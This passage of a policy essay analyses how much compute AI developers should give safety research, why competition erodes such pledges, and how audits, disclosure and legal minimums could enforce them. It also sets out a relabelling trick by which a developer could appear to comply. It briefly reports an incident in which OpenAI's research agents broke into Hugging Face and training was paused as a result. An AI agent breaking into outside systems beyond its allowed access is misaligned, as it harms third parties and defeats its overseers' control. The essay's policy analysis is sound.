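The paper is a preprint from November 2026, and Gan used Claude to help derive the algebra, write the simulations and edit the text. He says he checked all of it, and independent numerical methods reproduced his results closely. Those checks make an arithmetic mistake less likely, but they can't show whether safety research has square-root returns.

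### Can anyone set the share before knowing what works?

A skeptic could say that any share set now is a guess, because nobody knows which kinds of safety research will succeed, and that a developer might do better to hold its compute until a method looks promising.

Gan's comparison of 13 possible kinds of safety research is partly a reply, because it found that overlooking spillover costs a regulator far more than not knowing how productive the research is. These results are for a fixed plan that gives safety 14.5 percent of compute at customers' expense:

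| What safety research turns out to be like | Risk at the starting split | Risk under the fixed plan | Extra risk from not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as productive as assumed | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 points |
| As productive as assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 points |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0.0 points |
| As productive as assumed, with spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 points |

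The zeros in the last column mean that productivity doesn't change which plan is best. Customers lose the same amount under a given plan at every productivity level, so the best choice is still the plan with the most safety research among those with an acceptable loss to customers. Productivity does change the outcome, since the risk under the same plan ranges from 31 to 97 percent.

Spillover affects the choice because it lowers the cost to customers. In Gan's spillover cases, a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. A regulator who had known this could have reduced the risk to about 53 percent at the same cost to customers. The 5.4 points are therefore mostly a reduction the regulator missed, since the spillover itself raises the risk under the fixed plan by only about half a point.

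This answers the skeptic only if somebody has already decided how much customers should lose. Gan holds that amount fixed, so his regulator never considers whether the sacrifice is worthwhile. Jones does, and in his model the best amount to spend can range from 16 percent of GDP to nothing, depending on how effective the spending is. The first row of the table shows why effectiveness matters. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, customers give up 11.5 percent of their services to lower the risk by about one point. Some people would still accept that, given what is at stake, but many would rather use the same sacrifice to slow capability research, or would want a much longer delay.

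The productivity of safety research matters even more when a developer commits to a limit on risk. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what it would take to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling of about 1 percent without delaying any capability level by more than 12 months. Without protection, the danger from the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge would have to halve it almost six times. That would take at least 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows, even if every chip were used for safety research. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no division of compute could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

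The skeptic is therefore right that nobody can yet promise a level of safety by fixing safety's share of research capacity, but that isn't a reason to wait. In the model, knowledge gained early protects for longer, and developers can only find out which safety research works by doing some. Waiting would make more sense if progress depended on an idea that more compute would not help anyone find. Even then, a developer could use a modest share to test whether that was so.

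The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute for safety research, low enough that little would go wrong if companies secretly spent all of it on capabilities. It would then adjust the rules until the research seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to something like 25 percent. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but there is no agreed measure of safety progress, so somebody would have to judge when it had occurred.

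## What would hold a developer to a promised share?

OpenAI's 2023 pledge had no schedule, no definition of safety research and no outside check, so the company could say it was keeping its promise while the team it had announced ran short of chips. Better wording would fix some of these gaps. But a developer would still have reasons, many of them competitive, to give safety less than it promised or less than its own leaders think right.

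### Why a developer may choose too little

When a developer moves chips from capability research to safety, it alone loses time and perhaps its lead. But it gets only part of the benefit, because a catastrophe at one company would also ruin its competitors and many people with no financial stake in any of them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on this for three identical developers. He uses the takeoff model from his other papers, in which H is the danger added up over the whole period. He then calculates how much one more month of delay must lower H before a developer will accept it:

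required fall in H = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly loss from waiting. The winner gets a prize worth a fraction π of the industry's eventual value, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning. With Gan's values (N = 3, r = 0.0025, π = 0.075 and κ = ½), the required fall is about 0.083. If the three developers chose a single speed together, they would accept the month's delay for a fall of only 0.0025.

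Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the prize. The rest arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it behaves as if the loss from waiting were three times as large.

Gan assumed that competing developers put half their compute into capability research, then worked out how much the prize would have to matter for them to choose that. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the required fall is 0.017. His result shows how competition could push developers far from what they would choose together. He did not measure how fierce the competition is, so the result does not show how far competition has pushed them.

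His developers also choose only their speed, with safety's share fixed at 5 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the choice between speed and safety directly. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence, but uses resources that could have gone to safety. If more firms divide the same pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

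When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects to lose, on average, from reaching the goal. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe at another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This might explain why some executives warn about a technology they spend billions to build, although a sincere belief that their own company will be more careful than the others would also explain it.

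### Does cheaper compute help?

A developer with more compute could do more safety research without doing less of anything else. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine whether competitors would become safer as compute gets cheaper. Each one buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. Performance decides who is likely to win, and a disaster costs everyone. The two outputs are

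performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

where safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well each kind of research scales with compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe.

Suppose both kinds of research have square-root returns, so α and β are both ½, and a developer doubles its compute while keeping safety's share the same. Its odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19 percent if θ is ½, but fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5. A developer that keeps exactly to its promised share may therefore still become less safe as its compute grows.

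Jensen and colleagues find that for identical competitors, cheaper compute lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. They checked this by solving many cases numerically but did not prove it. Nobody knows the real value of θ.

Subsidizing compute for the most careful company is not a reliable remedy either. In the model, a very large subsidy works because the company can win easily and spend the remaining compute on safety, but a moderate one can make competitors cut corners to keep up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect. Participants in pairs repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove the unsafe choices. People playing a game have much less at stake than an AI company, but it seems plausible that the company that is losing is the least likely to keep its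 promise.

### When would restraint spread?

If one developer keeps an expensive promise, its competitors might slow down too, or they might take advantage of it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly optimistic. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to being slower and safer leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

Gan finds a weaker response. When one of the three developers in his model cuts capability research to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved if all three make the same cut. Competitors barely react to a small cut, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller.

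Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms could restrain each other without a government. Each firm advances its capability at a speed it chooses between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. While the stronger firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its competitor's.

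The outcome depends on how high the danger is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain restraint, because either one gains by racing.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint can last and a permanent race cannot, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its competitor didn't.

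With α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances half as fast as capability can. They drop to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety advances nine tenths as fast. A danger of 0.3 would therefore lead to a race in the first case and allow restraint in the second.

Safety progress comes from outside the firms in this model, so they never choose a safety share. But if more safety research raised g, a larger share would also make it easier for competitors to hold back together. Firms already far ahead of safety would still race, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

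### Reasons to fund safety anyway

Developers sometimes fund safety research because of competition. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but wasn't safe. Similarly, a business that lets agents edit its files or send its emails will pay more for a model that follows instructions.

Liability gives a developer another reason to keep its promise, since it may have to pay for damage its models do. Damages for a leaked database might hurt a company, but a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay, so liability works worst for the risks that alignment research mostly addresses. Regulators can go further by blocking a release, which costs the developer money long before any disaster.

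Staff can also press a developer to keep its promise. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, as IFP recounts. Researchers who think their company neglects safety can leave, as Leike did, and good ones are hard to replace. But automation weakens this pressure, because a company whose agents do most of the research has less to fear from a resignation.

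Incidents may currently be the strongest reason for a developer to keep its promise. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so better control of those agents would have saved it research time. Even a developer that cared only about speed would want to prevent another such pause.

All of these pressures favor safety work that brings benefits soon, such as filters, security and monitoring. They give a developer much less reason to study how to align models that don't exist yet, which is what OpenAI promised to do in 2023. A binding share would make the most difference to that research.

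### Publishing the share

The easiest way to hold a developer to a promised share is to have it publish the figure regularly. It would have to state the total behind the share, the period covered and the kinds of work counted, and define all three the same way in every report. Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 is a start.

Publishing the share leaves the developer free to choose any number, and relies on customers, staff and politicians to object if it is low. It can also reward the wrong company, because one that counts safety research strictly and reports 6 percent looks worse than one that counts it loosely and reports 20 percent. Every developer therefore has a reason to loosen its definition. A standard definition would help, if the companies or a legislature could agree on one.

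IFP recommends that companies and industry bodies share information about trends and risks in automated research. It also wants Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protection and disclosure of how companies manage those risks. These disclosures could easily include regular figures for the safety share. Whistleblower protection may be just as useful. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI's team was short of compute, but the more detailed accounts came from people who were afraid to be named.

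### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators need the kind of access employees have, enough staff to use it, and permission to report what they find.

Fudenberg and Koh's argument for this does not depend on whether the public trusts AI companies. Suppose competitors can see a firm's capabilities only when it releases a model, a time L after building it. The firm can then race in secret and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before anyone responds. At moderate levels of danger, mutual restraint holds only if L is short enough, and evaluators shorten it by reporting on unreleased models.

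Likewise, a developer that suspects its competitors of quietly moving chips from safety back to capability research has little reason to keep its own promised safety share. Evaluators could reassure it, but only if they can share their findings outside the companies they evaluate. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that this is difficult, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A safety share reveals much less about a company's methods than that evidence presumably did, so a developer could let evaluators publish it every quarter without asking for approval.

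Embedding evaluators doesn't oblige a developer to give safety any particular share of its research capacity. The developer can also stop inviting them, and is most likely to do so when they have something embarrassing to report.

### What could an auditor see?

An auditor has the narrower job of checking a stated share against records. Some of this is fairly easy. Purchase contracts, power use and a walk through the data center show roughly how many chips a company has. Scheduling records show which job used which chips, and for how long.

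Training and inference usually look different as well. A big training run uses thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks. Serving customers involves a huge number of small jobs, and that number varies with the time of day. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts, which is inference, and then learns from them.

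Even real customer traffic can serve capability research. The AI Futures Project describes a developer that sells inference to an outside company, which uses it to generate training data and sends the data back. The auditor would see a paying customer, so to close this loophole the project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their customers' data.

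The purpose of an experiment is much harder to see. In the first section's example, an agent trained six small models to test whether a data filter made them less likely to deceive. If the filter had been meant to make them better at math, the chips would have run almost the same computations. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to read the researcher's request and the agent's notes, look at the questions the agent asked the models, and find out which team used the answer.

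Doing this for a sample of large projects seems manageable, but covering every experiment that tens of thousands of agents launch would require AI systems to read the records, many of which the developer's own models would have written. Research also sometimes has no single purpose. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability.

IFP wants the government to invest in better verification tools. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, lead a consortium with industry to develop the technology, set up hardware on which to test it, sponsor prizes and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. Such tools could help establish how many chips a developer used and for what kind of computation, but they would be less useful for determining whether an experiment was safety research.

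### Minimum shares set by law

A legal minimum would bind every large developer at once, so no company would fall behind by complying. The AI Futures Project proposes two minimums, one for outside customers (70 percent of compute) and one for safety research (eventually 25 percent).

Gan's results suggest why a minimum for safety alone would be weaker. When he requires every developer to give 25 percent of its compute to safety, developers take compute from customers and raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. By his formulas, it would have fallen to about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50, so the added capability research cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

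Real developers would probably not go that far, because they would lose revenue from customers, which Gan's race leaves out. A minimum for customers would still block this response directly.

The project would address the labeling problem by making developers publish what they do with the safety compute. Results would be public by default, and so would code, with exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A developer could also meet the requirement by giving compute to outside safety nonprofits. A company that did capability research on these chips would pay for all of it, and its competitors would get the results. The auditor would mainly check that the work had been published, and would rarely have to decide what it was for.

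Gan's analysis of open publication supports this reasoning. In his model, if every capability finding reached all developers at once, no developer could use a finding to get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. He adds that in practice findings are published late, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read whatever is public.

Publication could also make the safety research worse. A team that has to release its code may avoid working with the company's newest models and methods, which are the ones most worth studying. The AI Futures Project would therefore let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more, while the auditors made sure that any capability progress was still published. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish, such as a detailed test of how much a model helps with making a biological weapon.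 But a developer could use each of these exceptions to withhold other research that it would rather not share.

The project's alternative would keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from the capability insights in it, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. This would again require the judgment that publication was supposed to avoid.

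Another of the project's proposals limits model labor instead of chips. Developers could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Safety teams would want an exemption, which would give every capability team a reason to present its work as safety research. One option the project gives is to allow safety research only on compute whose results are public.

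The project would ultimately prefer a limit on each company's estimated risk, because such a limit rewards anything that makes development safer. It concedes that this might not give companies enough reason to do long-run safety research. A minimum share of compute would at least support some. The project also thinks a government would find a minimum share harder to use against a company it disliked, since the same percentage applies to everyone.

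IFP is more cautious, and none of its 23 recommendations sets a minimum share. It would encourage companies to move resources only once their automated research crosses a danger threshold. It wants to avoid any policy that puts careful companies at a disadvantage or creates a regulator that someone could misuse. A uniform minimum should mostly avoid the first problem, but whether it avoids the second depends on who appoints the auditors.

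Companies could agree among themselves on a share, but competitors who jointly limit their research may run into antitrust law. Gan notes that even regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

### What existing rules require

No major rule yet sets a safety share. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, comes closest. Its safety and security chapter commits a company's management to overseeing the resources of the people responsible for managing severe risks, including computing resources, staff, money and access to information. The resources must be appropriate to the risks, but the code gives no number. A developer could probably meet this requirement by equipping the teams that test and protect its current models, without putting more into alignment research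 for later ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, for example as research agents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law specifies how developers must divide their agents' work between safety and capabilities.

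Six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for four layers of control, which Gan describes as internal controls on models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary and has no penalties. It reserves no compute for safety research, does not limit capability research and does not require companies to publish the audits. Its auditors would be well placed to check a safety share if the companies agreed on one.

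### How to reach 20 percent without moving a chip

Suppose a law requires safety to get 20 percent of research compute. The hypothetical developer from the first section has 50,000 research chips and uses 4,000 of them for safety, or 8 percent. To comply honestly, it would have to move 6,000 chips out of capability research. It could instead change its labels:

| What the developer does | Chips counted as safety | Chips counted as research | Reported share |
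|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4,000 | 50,000 | 8% |
| Counts 3,000 chips used for training on human ratings | 7,000 | 50,000 | 14% |
| Counts 800 chips that monitor its capability agents | 7,800 | 50,000 | 15.6% |
| Counts 700 chips that measure how well new models can hack | 8,500 | 50,000 | 17% |
| Reclassifies 7,500 chips that tune models for products as serving customers | 8,500 | 42,500 | 20% |

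Every chip is still doing what it did before, and the next capability level will arrive just as soon, with no more safety research done by then. Yet the developer has hardly lied, since one could reasonably count the ratings, the monitoring and the hacking tests as safety work. The last step raises the share by shrinking the total, which has nothing to do with safety.

A careful rule could stop most of this. If the law measured the share against all compute, the last step would achieve nothing, because the total would still be 100,000 chips. Ten percent of all compute would be the same 10,000 chips as 20 percent of research compute is now. The developer would have to give safety research more chips whenever it bought more to serve customers, and it might resent that, but the rule would be harder to cheat.

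Separating research from daily operation would exclude the 800 monitoring chips. A duty to publish would discourage the developer from counting the ratings toward the promised share, since it would have to show competitors how it makes its models useful. The hacking tests are harder to judge because they can be real safety research, and the developer would have a good reason to keep the details secret. An auditor would therefore have to look at what the company did with the results.

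The developer could also move the 6,000 chips to safety research and waste them. It might give safety its oldest chips, if the law counted chips and not the work they can do, or have agents repeat minor variations of experiments whose results are already known. The work would be correctly labeled as safety research and promptly published, so outsiders could see that it was worthless. But the developer would still have met the 20 percent rule unless somebody had the authority to judge the quality of the work.
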